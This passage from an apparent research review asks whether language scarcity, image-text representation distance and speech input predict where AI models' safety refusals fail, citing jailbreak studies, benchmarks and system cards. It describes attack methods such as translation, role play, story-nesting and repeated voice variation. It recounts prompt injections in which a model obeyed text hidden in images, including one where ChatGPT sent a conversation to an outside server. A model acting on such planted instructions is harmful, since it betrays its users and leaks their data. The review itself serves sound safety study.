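The last row, which sets the order of the columns, measures how well scarcity orders the 14 languages other than English. Take any two of them from different web-share groups. The pair agrees with the scarcity rule if the scarcer language has the higher rate, and disagrees if it has the lower one. Then

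rank correlation = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

The order of the languages follows scarcity closely in Apertus v1.5 8B, a Swiss model, but barely in Google's Gemma 4 31B. The score for each model is the number of language pairs that scarcity orders correctly minus the number it orders incorrectly, divided by the total of 60. A score of 1 means that scarcity orders every pair correctly, and 0 means that it does no better than guessing. Apertus scores 0.73 (51 pairs agree, 7 disagree and 2 are ties), and Gemma scores 0.17 (35 agree and 25 disagree). Replacing the web shares with the Minionese tiers, on 11 languages, gives 0.73 for Apertus and 0.29 for Gemma.

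All eight correlations are positive, which gives the scarcity rule some support, but the exact values are rough because they come from 14 languages, only two of them low-resource. The correlations also don't measure the size of the gap. Scarcity orders the languages fairly well for Qwen3.5, but the model's highest unsafe rate in the table is 0.7%, so a tester would learn little from the ranking. The correlations don't show how English compares with the other languages either. Llama 3.3 gave unsafe answers to 8.0% of the English requests and to 5.3% of the translated ones on average, yet its unsafe rates in the other languages still follow scarcity closely, with a correlation of 0.70. A forecaster has to predict separately whether a model is safest in English and how its other languages rank.

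Poor writing can hide a safety gap, as the results for Apertus 8B show. Its rate in Amharic, 4.9%, ties with French for the lowest in its column. In a second set of results, Neuwinger and colleagues report 31.8% for the same model in Amharic and 26.7% in Yoruba, while most of its other rates hardly change. The most likely reason is that the second set excludes degenerate responses, such as endless repetition, which were counted as safe in the first. With the second set of rates, the correlation for Apertus 8B rises from 0.18 to 0.58, so whether scarcity predicts failure in this model depends largely on how testers count degenerate responses.

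Apertus v1.5, its successor, writes more usable text in these languages but refuses far less often in them than in English. It refused 33% of the harmless requests in English, 3.1% in Yoruba and none in Hausa. When Neuwinger and colleagues put local people, groups or events into the harmful requests, its rate in Hausa rose from 11.1% to 38.6%. That substitution changes a request's content as well as its language, so the increase isn't purely a format gap. The substitution lowered the average rate in most of the models.

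### When scarce languages are safer

The 2023 pattern can reverse in the smallest models. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 models of up to 5 billion parameters on 70 harmful questions translated into six languages. Many of the models officially support only English, and attacks on these succeeded more often in Chinese and Italian than in Bengali and Swahili. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models had picked up some Chinese and Italian by accident in pretraining but could not write coherent Bengali or Swahili, which made attacks in those languages fail. This is a hypothesis, but it is consistent with the Amharic result for Apertus 8B.

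Incoherence cannot explain every reversal. Zhang and colleagues ran MultiJail on 61 configurations of 16 commercial models from five companies, varying the sampling settings and collecting ten answers to each request. Twenty-two failed most often in English, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok and all four from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English requests and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok had misunderstood the languages with less training data. Only 2.2% of its responses showed incomprehension, and correcting for them changed the rates by less than a percentage point.

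OpenAI's GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese on the same requests, as the scarcity rule predicts. But on a second test set, eight GPT configurations failed most in English, while eight of the Grok configurations that had failed most in English on the first set no longer did. The choice of requests can therefore change whether a company's models fail most in English or in a language with less training data. Google's Gemini models are another exception because they resisted the translation attacks in a 2025 study of conversation structure.

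To separate the causes, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a model from educational testing, where statisticians estimate a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty from the same answers:

P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

Here θ is the AI model's general tendency to respond safely, and δ is its adjustment for the language. The opposing terms are β, the difficulty of the request in English; γ, the general difficulty of the language; and τ, the extra difficulty of this request in this language. The factor α measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones, and the function σ turns the result into a probability. A rule based only on a language's web share in effect predicts only γ.

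Zhang and colleagues also tested how well such quantities predict individual outcomes. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen safe case above a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5. Predictions from each language's average rate alone scored 0.53, while the full model scored 0.94. A ranking by web share also gives each language a single number, so it could hardly have beaten 0.53 on these data. When they withheld all data on one language, the full model still scored 0.875 because it had data on the AI models and the requests. The test is somewhat stricter than the scarcity claim requires, since that claim is only about averages, but it shows that little of the variation in outcomes is between languages.

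Some differences between languages are unrelated to data scarcity. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) compared US English with Mexican Spanish, both of which have plenty of text. They gave four commercial models 363 attack scenarios, with human translations, and had nine native speakers of each language rate the answers. They counted any rating above "not at all harmful" as a successful attack. The table gives the success rates for requests without images.

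| Model | US English | Mexican Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 10.5% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 33.3% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 36.4% |

Pixtral Large, from the French company Mistral, was the weakest model in English, and Alibaba's Qwen Omni was the weakest in Spanish. Each language had different raters, but a difference in leniency alone would have shifted all four models in the same direction.

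Ford and colleagues attribute the drop in Spanish to safety training being tuned to the rhetoric of English attacks. That explanation seems to predict the opposite result, because a model that learned to recognise attacks mainly in English should refuse more of them in English. A simpler possibility, which they acknowledge, is that role play and persuasion written for English lose some of their force in translation. The drop was largest for role play. Either way, ranking languages by their amount of web text would have predicted almost no difference between English and Spanish, yet the rate for Pixtral Large differed by 22 points.

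### Does the model recognise the harm?

Scarce data could weaken refusal in two ways. A model might be too weak in a language to recognise that a request is harmful, or it might recognise the harm and still not refuse. More pretraining text would help with the first problem, but the second needs safety training that connects recognition to refusal.

Aziz and colleagues tried to tell these apart by looking inside three small open-weight models. They tested the models on 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. Averaged over the models, refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 78.9% in medium-resource and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The models refused only 9.8% of the harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they were failing specifically to refuse harmful requests, rather than refusing at random or no longer following instructions.

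At each layer, a model represents a request as a long list of numbers, its internal state. Aziz and colleagues averaged these states over harmful requests and over harmless ones in the ten high-resource languages, and took the difference as a direction that stands for harmfulness:

v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

The harmfulness score of a new request x is s(x) = h(x) · v, which measures how far the model's internal state h(x) lies along that direction. The direction helps cause refusal, since removing it while the model was running cut refusal of harmful requests in the high-resource languages to nearly zero in one model and below 15% in the other two.

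The direction came entirely from high-resource languages, yet it also separated harmful from harmless requests in low-resource ones. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some where the model refused few of the harmful requests. But harmful requests scored lower overall in the low-resource languages, so fewer reached the level at which the model refuses. Artificially adding more of the direction restored many of the refusals, and languages with less training data needed a larger amount.

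A small amount of data in the target language also helped. Aziz and colleagues built a classifier on the high-resource languages, adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language, and used it to decide when to add the direction. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from about 34 percentage points without the intervention to 54.5 with it. A few dozen examples should not have been enough if the models had no usable representation of harm in these languages. Scarce web text could still be part of the cause by weakening that representation, but the models can already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones better than their answers suggest.

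Ifebi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for languages with moderately scarce training data, but a different one for those with the least. For Minionese, they translated 385 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request of the same structure and length, and tested three small models. In the tier with Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, a simple classifier could still detect harmfulness from the models' internal states, even where the models often failed to refuse. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifier's accuracy fell almost to chance in the later layers.

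They also measured the angle between the directions that carry harmfulness in English and in each other language. The angle is 0° if the model uses the same directions for both languages and 90° if the directions have nothing in common. It was between 40° and 65° for the well-resourced languages and close to 90° for those with the least training data. A refusal mechanism that responds to the English directions would therefore receive little signal from a harmful request in Zulu.

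The two studies share two of their three models, and both include Yoruba, so their disagreement about the scarcest languages is real. Differences in measurement may explain some of it. Aziz and colleagues read the signal at the middle layer where it affected refusal most, while Ifebi and colleagues report a collapse in later layers. Their harmless twins also differ from the harmful requests in only a few words, which makes them harder to tell apart, particularly after machine translation. Until somebody runs both measurements on the same requests, it is unclear whether more safety data alone would be enough for languages like Yoruba.

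Scarce training data seems to predict missing refusals much better than it predicts harmful answers. In Minionese, Ifebi and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8% of the translated requests in the best-resourced languages, 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba. Those figures include every response that wasn't a refusal, whether or not it was harmful. Neuwinger and colleagues tested the same model but counted only unsafe answers, and found rates between 7% and 13% in Chinese, German, French and Spanish, 27% in Zulu and 20% in Yoruba. The two studies also used different requests, but their results are close for the well-resourced languages and differ by a factor of four or five for Zulu and Yoruba.

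Minionese also includes a well-resourced language that behaves like a scarce one. When Ifebi and colleagues wrote Chinese in Latin letters, Llama failed to refuse 97% of the requests. Little of the enormous amount of Chinese text is in Latin letters, so a measure of scarcity should account for the written form as well as the language. Many of those responses may have been harmless, as most responses to Latin-letter Arabic were in Bin Safi's tests. Swahili is an exception within its tier, because 95% of requests got past Aya, a model built for many languages. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that a language's tier is an imperfect guide to its risk.

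### Adding only safety data

Neuwinger and colleagues' training experiment comes closest to separating the two kinds of scarcity. They started with three small models that had already had safety training. They trained these further on general instructions mixed with refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones, in 44 languages. They then trained each model to prefer good answers over bad ones it had produced itself. The tests covered 43 of those languages (all but English) and 16 more that were not in the new safety data. The table gives the average rate of unsafe answers before and after.

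| Model | 43 trained languages | 16 held-out languages |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

Apertus's rate fell from 26.7% to 1.2% in Yoruba and from 31.8% to 1.3% in Amharic when new safety data included both languages, although the amount of Yoruba on the web did not change during the experiment. Hausa and Zulu, which also have little web text, were not in the new data and improved much less, from 11.1% to 6.9% and from 12.4% to 9.7% respectively. Scarce web text alone did not keep Yoruba and Amharic unsafe, but it seems to have mattered more where safety data was also missing.

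Many held-out languages improved without any examples of their own, so missing safety data does not mean a language will fail. Apertus's rate fell from 13.7% to 1.7% in Basque and from 9.3% to 1.3% in Welsh. But Olmo's rate rose from 5.8% to 23.1% in Amharic, which was one of the trained languages. Neuwinger and colleagues do not explain this rise. The extra training may have taught Olmo to write usable Amharic without teaching it to refuse reliably. If so, this would be a small-scale example of the rise in risk that comes with better reading.

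The training also raised Olmo's refusal rate on the harmless HarmBench variants from 2.7% to 19.8% and lowered Llama's score on a school mathematics test from 84.0% to 68.5%. The results rely on an automated judge. Its ratings of individual answers from Apertus and Llama matched those of two other judges only moderately, but unsafe answers also became rarer by both judges' ratings.

After training, Apertus's rates in the 14 languages of the earlier table were all between 0.4% and 1.4%, so a ranking by web share had almost nothing left to predict. A list of the languages in the safety data is more useful, but only the developer has it. The languages to test first are those missing from that list in which the model can already write a competent answer, and web share is a reasonable way to order them when no better measure exists. An outsider without the list has to use web share both to guess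 which languages are missing and to order them. This would have ranked the languages of Apertus v1.5 well and those of Gemma 4 hardly better than chance.

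## Does the distance between images and text inside a model predict failure?

Forecasters can rank written languages by counting web pages, but those counts help little when the new format is an image. Researchers have instead measured how differently a model represents images and text internally, which is called a *representation distance*. The hypothesis is that a refusal learned on text will work less well on inputs that the model represents very differently from text.

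### How an image reaches a language model

Many open models that accept images have three parts. A *vision encoder* turns a picture into lists of numbers, roughly one list for each small patch. A *projector*, often a small neural network, converts each list into the form that the language model uses for text tokens. The language model then processes these image tokens and the text tokens as one sequence. LLaVA v1.5, a widely studied open model, uses 576 tokens for each picture and builds on an existing language model called Vicuna.

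Developers first train the projector on captioned pictures and leave the other two parts unchanged. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, write the quantity that this training minimises as

L = −log P(caption | projected image)

L falls as the language model gives the correct caption a higher probability. The formula doesn't require a picture of a knife to be near the word "knife", so the projector can put image tokens in a region that text never occupies, as long as the language model can still write the caption. Images and text share an *embedding space*, meaning that the same coordinates describe both, but they may lie far apart in it. In LLaVA, the distances between image and text tokens were more than 30 times as large as those between text tokens.

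This separation could keep a model that learned to refuse harmful text from refusing when a request includes an image. The image might lower the request's score along the harmfulness direction that Aziz and colleagues identified, as a low-resource language does. *VLM-GUARD* (2025) gives some evidence for this. LLaVA gave harmful answers to 15 of 100 harmful requests sent as plain text, and to 34 when a blank image was added. Harmful and harmless requests were mostly separate in a plot of the model's internal states, but they overlapped when the image was added.

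Fine-tuning may also weaken refusal. After training the projector, developers train the model to answer questions about images, which usually changes the language model too. Fine-tuning can't explain the difference between 15% and 34%, because both figures come from the same finished model, but it complicates any comparison between a vision model and the language model it was built from.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4V

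The best-documented early forecast about images came from OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), published as the company prepared to release image input for GPT-4. It identified text inside images as a new route for jailbreaks. OpenAI reasoned that searching the typed text for known attacks would miss anything written in a picture. It made this forecast without measuring the distance between images and text inside the model.

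To test whether this mattered, OpenAI turned a large set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots. It also replaced up to two words in each request in its existing safety tests with pictures. After training on similar requests, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. OpenAI added a tool that extracted text from images and a filter that checked the text for harmful content. On screenshots of requests that should be refused, the model and the refusal system together met OpenAI's target of refusing 100%.

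This forecast specified a format, a model and a refusal rate before the broad release. But OpenAI had finished training the model in 2022 and was testing it directly, so the forecast mainly predicted what the public would try. The 100% refusal rate also doesn't show that the model's own refusals extended to images, because a tool that extracts text from an image turns the request back into text, where the older safeguards work.

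Early users found other problems with text in images. The Decoder's *To hack GPT-4's vision, all you need is an image* describes an image containing instructions too faint for people to see, which the model read and followed. Hidden writing on a CV made the model recommend hiring the applicant, though the CV's creator said the trick did not always work. Writing in a cartoon made ChatGPT send the contents of a conversation to an outside server.

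In these examples, the model obeyed instructions from a picture as if they came from its user. These mostly aren't format gaps, because the model wouldn't have refused the same instructions in plain text. A filter for harmful content would also have had little reason to flag the faint message or the CV. OpenAI had picked the right format, and these examples don't contradict its refusal rate, but its published tests of text in images concentrated on jailbreaks and harmful requests.

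### Measuring the distance

OpenAI's method needs a model that can already follow instructions. A distance can be measured earlier. Yang and colleagues used the *Modality Integration Rate* (MIR), which compares image tokens with text tokens at every layer of the language model:

MIR = log [ D₁ + D₂ + … + D_K ]

K is the number of layers, and D_k is the distance between the two groups of tokens at layer k. To calculate it, the researchers rescale the tokens so that the text tokens have an average length of 1, remove outliers, and apply a standard formula called the Fréchet distance:

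D = ‖μ_image − μ_text‖² + Tr( Σ_image + Σ_text − 2(Σ_image Σ_text)^½ )

The first term measures how far apart the centres (μ) of the two groups are. The second compares how the groups spread around those centres, using their covariance matrices (Σ). Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A low MIR means the model represents images and text in similar ways.

The measurement needs few samples and no harmful material. *Deciphering Cross-Modal Alignment in Large Vision-Language Models with Modality Integration Rate* (2024), which introduced MIR, used ordinary images and unrelated news text. The MIR of the pretrained LLaVA 7B stayed between 3.374 and 3.379 with 20 to 1,000 samples. Yang and colleagues got 3.35 for the same model.

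They compared MIR with safety in a handful of small open models. Each model received 750 harmful written requests from a test set called HADES, each paired with a related photograph from the web. A single judge model, Beaver-dam-7B, classified the answers as harmful or not. The rate of unsafe answers had a correlation of 0.71 with MIR after fine-tuning and 0.78 with MIR after pretraining. The two MIR measurements had a correlation of 0.93 with each other.

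The pretraining figure matters most for forecasting. At that stage the model cannot yet respond usefully to instructions, so a refusal test would reveal little. If MIR at that stage predicts how unsafe the finished model will be, a developer can change the projector or its training before paying for the rest of training.

The evidence is thin, though. With five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and neither 0.71 nor 0.78 does. Yang and colleagues list MIR values for five existing models, but these include only three different pretraining values, because two versions of LLaVA share one value at each of two sizes. The two smaller versions both start at 3.35 but end at 3.09 and 3.81 after fine-tuning, so the pretraining value could not have predicted the difference between them. The listed values also give a correlation of about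 0.86 between pretraining and fine-tuning, so the 0.93 seems to depend on which models are included. The models also differ in size and training data, either of which could affect safety separately. No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison on a larger set of models.

### Reducing the distance

Yang and colleagues also ran an experiment, which is stronger evidence than a correlation across different models. They trained LLaVA's projector again with a penalty on the average squared distance between image and text tokens:

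total loss = caption loss + α × average squared distance

The factor α stops the penalty from overwhelming the caption loss. The rest of the training stayed the same, so the penalty is the likely cause of any change in safety. The experiment was repeated with ShareGPT4V, a similar model trained on better captions. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers. Vicuna received only text.

| Test | Vicuna | LLaVA | LLaVA with penalty | ShareGPT4V | ShareGPT4V with penalty |
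|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, web photographs | 26.1 | 68.3 | 52.0 | 47.2 | 36.4 |
| HADES, generated images | 26.1 | 68.1 | 63.2 | 62.3 | 37.7 |
| HADES, adversarial images | 26.1 | 59.1 | 48.0 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench, generated images | 2.6 | 31.4 | 29.8 | 28.0 | 26.2 |
| MM-SafetyBench, drawn text | 2.6 | 30.4 | 25.9 | 26.6 | 24.7 |
| MM-SafetyBench, both | 2.6 | 36.4 | 36.4 | 34.0 | 28.4 |
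| FigStep, drawn text | 0.5 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 46.9 | 35.1 |
| Average | 12.4 | 50.4 | 44.8 | 39.5 | 30.6 |

The paper's headline reduction of 16.3% is the fall from 68.3% to 52.0% in the first row, so it is in percentage points and comes from one test. LLaVA's average fell by 5.6 points, about a seventh of the difference between LLaVA and Vicuna. LLaVA improved most on HADES, which keeps the harmful request in writing and puts a picture beside it. The fall was only 0.2 points on FigStep, which draws the request as text in a picture. ShareGPT4V improved by 11.8 points on FigStep, however, so the penalty can help some models with drawn text.

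The penalty lowered LLaVA's MIR after fine-tuning from 3.81 to 1.85, below the original ShareGPT4V's 2.53. The altered LLaVA still gave more unsafe answers than ShareGPT4V on six of the seven tests. Reducing the distance seems to make a given model somewhat safer, but a smaller distance does not reliably identify the safer of two models.

The penalty's effect also depended on the layers and the training stage at which the researchers applied it. Penalising the distance in the first three layers or the last layer cut unsafe answers by only about 5 points on the HADES web photographs and slightly increased them on the generated images. Applying the penalty during fine-tuning instead helped little and sometimes left the model unable to produce useful output.

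### Direction matters as well as distance

If distance from text weakened refusal, adding an image should make models refuse less. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, tested this by attaching a blank white image to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. They used 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for 22 settings in all.

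To measure each model's overall readiness to refuse, they used a threshold from signal detection theory:

c = −½ [ z(H) + z(F) ]

H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A lower c means that the model refuses more of both. The blank image clearly changed the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making it stricter in ten and looser in seven. The table shows refusal rates for two pairs of closely related models.

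| Model | Harmless: text only → blank image | Harmful: text only → blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 50.3% → 77.6% | 96.9% → 98.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 50.8% → 27.8% | 97.5% → 93.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B Mixed | 56.8% → 71.9% | 87.2% → 95.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B Clean | 20.9% → 4.8% | 61.8% → 29.3% |

In each pair, the same blank image made one model refuse more and the other refuse less. The two models probably share their image pretraining and differ in their later training. If so, a distance measured at the end of pretraining would be the same for both and could not have predicted which one would become less safe.

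Zhang and colleagues did not measure MIR, but one of their experiments suggests why distance alone is not enough to predict failure. They calculated the average change that the blank image made to the internal state of Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct at the last input token. When they added this change to the model's internal state for requests without an image, it refused 65 of 100 harmless requests, up from 44. When they added a change of the same size in a random direction, it refused 39, which was not clearly different from 44. A distance measure would treat the two changes as equal. In theory, a small enough distance limits how differently a model can behave, but its behaviour may not differ even when the distance is large.

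The refusal threshold could also shift when the image did not change how the model represented the request. In 19 settings the image came after the text, and because these models process input from left to right, their internal states for the words of the request were identical with and without the image. The threshold still shifted clearly in 14 of those settings. In most models, neutral text of the same length did not reproduce the shift, but an ordinary photograph had almost the same effect as the blank canvas.

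Another test is to replace the picture with a written caption, which removes the distance altogether. Earlier studies found that this made models safer, but in *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), it did not improve two of three models and helped the third only slightly. This may be because the danger in that test often lay in small visual details that the captions left out.

A model may also recognise what is in a picture and still misjudge whether it is safe. Qu, Backes and Zhang (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts*, tested eight models on 75 unsafe concepts. Most of the models recognised the concepts accurately but sometimes classified them as safe, and the open-source models handled pictures and words differently. MIR cannot detect this problem directly because it compares all image tokens with all text tokens, whether or not they carry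 information about harm. A measure of the refusal signal might do better. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites work in which that signal collapsed in a model's middle layers when image and text conflicted.

### Does the gap persist in newer models?

In open models, the distance between images and text does predict failure. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) tested three reasoning models on 100 FigStep requests, with written safety guidance in the prompt. Moving the harmful content from text into an image raised attack success from 0% to 51.5% in LLaVA-CoT, from 25.3% to 39.2% in R1-OneVision and from 2% to 21% in MiMo-VL. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026), which presents four kinds of visual attack, also concludes that safety training on text does not automatically extend to images.

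The pattern is different for commercial models. Ford and colleagues compared attacks in English and Spanish, and each attack scenario also had a version with an image. The table gives the English success rates for the models they tested and for an earlier generation tested on the same scenarios.

| Model | Text only | With image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.3% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% |
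| GPT-4o | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% |
| Pixtral 12B | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31.9% | 45.4% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% |

Images made little difference to how often attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or Qwen Omni, and they made Pixtral Large safer. Results from earlier models would have predicted this poorly. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 22 points less often with images, but that advantage disappeared in GPT-5, and the 14-point gap in Qwen VL Plus nearly closed in its successor. These averages could still hide a gap for requests written inside an image, because only 89 of the 363 image versions contained text in the picture. Most of the others paired harmful text with a harmless image.

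Attacks built around a harmful image were more effective in Spanish than in English, but role-play attacks were not. A forecaster therefore can't simply add the effect of a language to the effect of an image.

Developers report high rates of safe output for requests that include images, but these rates do not measure the gap because developers do not report results for the same requests in text alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports safe output for between 96.9% and 99.0% of disallowed requests that combine text and images, across four categories. The card's text scores are lower, at 82.7% for hate and 87.8% for self-harm, but OpenAI chose those text conversations because earlier models handled them badly, so comparing the two sets would wrongly suggest that adding an image makes the model safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports general improvement over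 GPT-5.6 Sol on the same kind of image test.

Results from independent tests vary more between companies. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) compared seven models that process or generate text and images. According to its project page, GPT-5.2 gave safe responses to 92.14% of the image-and-text benchmark, while Grok 4.1 Fast and Doubao 1.8 scored far lower. The models had particular difficulty with harm implied by memes, where some scores were as low as 44%.

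Nobody outside these companies can check whether MIR explains the differences, because calculating it requires a model's internal states. It may also work differently in models such as GPT-4V, which OpenAI pretrained on text and images together instead of adding images through a separately trained projector. The best-supported use of MIR is to compare versions of the projector before fine-tuning, when a developer is attaching a vision encoder to an existing language model. Once the model can follow instructions, the developer can measure the gap directly by giving it the same harmful requests as typed text and as screenshots.

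## Does refusal learned in text carry over to speech and video?

A spoken request usually contains the same words as a typed one, so refusal should carry over to speech more easily than to images. Video is harder because a clip can show something harmful that nobody says aloud or writes on screen. Results since 2024 mostly fit this expectation. Commercial models have refused plain spoken requests about as reliably as typed ones, but they have done worse when the harm, or the sign of it, was in the sound or the picture instead of the words.

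### Two ways to process speech

Early voice assistants transcribed speech and sent the transcript to a language model. Refusal carries over in such a system, apart from transcription errors, because the model receives only text. But transcription adds delay and discards tone of voice and background sounds.

Newer models process sound directly. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces this change and describes a design much like that of image models, with a sound encoder in place of the vision encoder. An *omni-model* is a single model that handles text, images, audio and sometimes video.

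Some of these models pass continuous sound features to the language model, while others cut speech into discrete units that the language model treats like extra text tokens. According to Luo and colleagues, discrete units can lose sounds that matter for safety, while continuous features keep them but give attackers more to manipulate. In both designs, refusal carries over only if the model's internal representation of speech is close enough to its representation of text.

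### OpenAI's test of GPT-4o

OpenAI tested whether safety training in text carried over to speech in GPT-4o, an omni-model, while the model's new voice mode was still in a limited trial. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company converted its existing text safety tests to synthetic speech, played them to the model and scored a transcript of each spoken answer. The model behaved safely in 95% of the text tests and 93% of the audio tests. It avoided refusing harmless requests in 81% of the text tests and 82% of the audio tests. OpenAI concluded that the safety training had carried over to speech.

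OpenAI also ran its existing moderation model on transcripts of what the user and GPT-4o said, and blocked harmful exchanges. The product therefore kept part of the older two-step design as a second safeguard.

OpenAI acknowledged that synthetic speech leaves out intonation, background noise and cross-talk (other people speaking at the same time), and warned that these could change the model's behaviour. It also expected speech synthesis to garble text that relies on symbols or spacing, and mostly left such text out of the tests. It did test accents, using 27 English voices from many countries, and found no difference in safety.

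Like the earlier test of image input, this test measured a finished model, so its results were a forecast of what other people would find. They could check the specific claim that plain spoken requests would succeed about two percentage points more often than typed ones, and they had a list of conditions in which that claim might fail.

### How the forecast held up

*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the broadest check on plain requests, tested 12 models on 246 harmful requests, given both as text and as synthetic speech, with GPT-4o grading the answers. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 17.0% of the typed requests and 21.5% of the spoken ones. GPT-4o's audio version did so for only 3.3% of the spoken requests, and its rate stayed between 3.2% and 4.1% when the researchers changed the accent, the speaker's gender or the speech software, or used recordings of real people.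 This outside test supports OpenAI's forecast for plain requests.

The average hides large differences between models. Attacks on LLaMA-Omni, an open model, succeeded 9.6% of the time in text and 58.9% in speech. That rise alone adds 4.1 points to the 12-model average, nearly the whole difference between speech and text. The rate barely rose for Qwen2-Audio (6.9% to 7.3%) and GLM-4-Voice (18.7% to 19.5%). SpeechGPT and Spirit LM gave harmful answers more often in text than in speech, which Peng and colleagues attribute to their poor understanding of speech.

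Peng and colleagues recommend discrete units because GLM-4-Voice, which uses them, behaved very similarly in speech and text. But discrete units were a weak predictor of similar behavior in their own results. SpeechGPT and Spirit LM also use discrete units but behaved quite differently in the two formats, while Qwen2-Audio uses continuous features and had almost no gap.

Smaller studies also differ on which format is safer. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Phi4 gave slightly more toxic answers to speech than to text, while Qwen2 did the reverse. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025), Qwen2.5-Omni failed to refuse 1.92% of typed requests, 0.38% of requests spoken in a neutral voice and no more than 0.70% in any emotional voice. Intonation, which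 OpenAI had left out, made little difference for this model.

*VoxSafeBench* (2026) reports that refusal of openly harmful requests stayed high when they moved from text to audio, and rose for Google's Gemini models. It also tests requests whose risk is clear only from the sound, for instance because someone else is talking nearby. When the researchers wrote the cue into a transcript, the model they used for comparison responded safely almost every time, but models that had to hear the cue did much worse. GPT-4o's audio version detected background speech in 57.5% of cases and took it into account in 8.3%. Gemini 3 Pro detected it in 91.5% and took it into account in 94.3%, so this failure is not inevitable in models that process sound directly.

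Deliberate attacks expose another limit of OpenAI's test. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed these attacks and tested ten open models on 100 harmful requests. Unmodified spoken requests succeeded 7.1% of the time. Placing the request inside a story raised the success rate to 37.6%, and repeatedly varying how the request was spoken raised it to 45.8%.

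Much of the second increase could come from the repeated tries rather than from a weakness specific to speech. If each try succeeded independently 7.1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in eight tries would be 45%. The variations also included changes of language, which is a separate format. Without a comparison using the same number of plain spoken tries, we can't tell how much the voice itself contributed.

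### A limit on how far speech and text can differ

These results don't explain why speech behaves like text in some models and not in others. *The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer with a theorem that a model must behave similarly in both formats if speech and text produce similar enough internal states.

They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Suppose that typed requests produce an internal state z with probability P_text(z), and the same requests in speech produce it with probability P_audio(z). Then

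KL = sum over all z of P_audio(z) × log [ P_audio(z) / P_text(z) ]

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. It grows as speech produces more states that text rarely produces.

Let f(z) be the chance that the model gives an unsafe answer from state z. The layers after z are the same for speech and text, so f is the same for both. For each format, the overall chance of an unsafe answer is therefore the average of f(z) over the states that format produces.

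Second, f(z) always lies between 0 and 1, so its averages over two distributions can differ by at most the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of states.

Third, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality says that the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). If the divergence is below d, then

| P_audio(unsafe) − P_text(unsafe) | ≤ √(d/2)

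At d = 2 the limit is 1. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the limit does not constrain the difference when the divergence is 2 or more. A system that transcribes speech perfectly has a divergence of zero and must behave identically in speech and text.

Chen and colleagues estimated the divergence for three kinds of text jailbreak, which they also converted to speech. The table compares the resulting limits with the harm scores they observed in two models.

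| Model | Type of attack | Estimated divergence | Limit on difference | Text score | Speech score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Persuasion | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Automatically developed strategies | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Request nested in formatted text | 3.33 | none | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| InteractiveOmni | Persuasion | 3.40 | none | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
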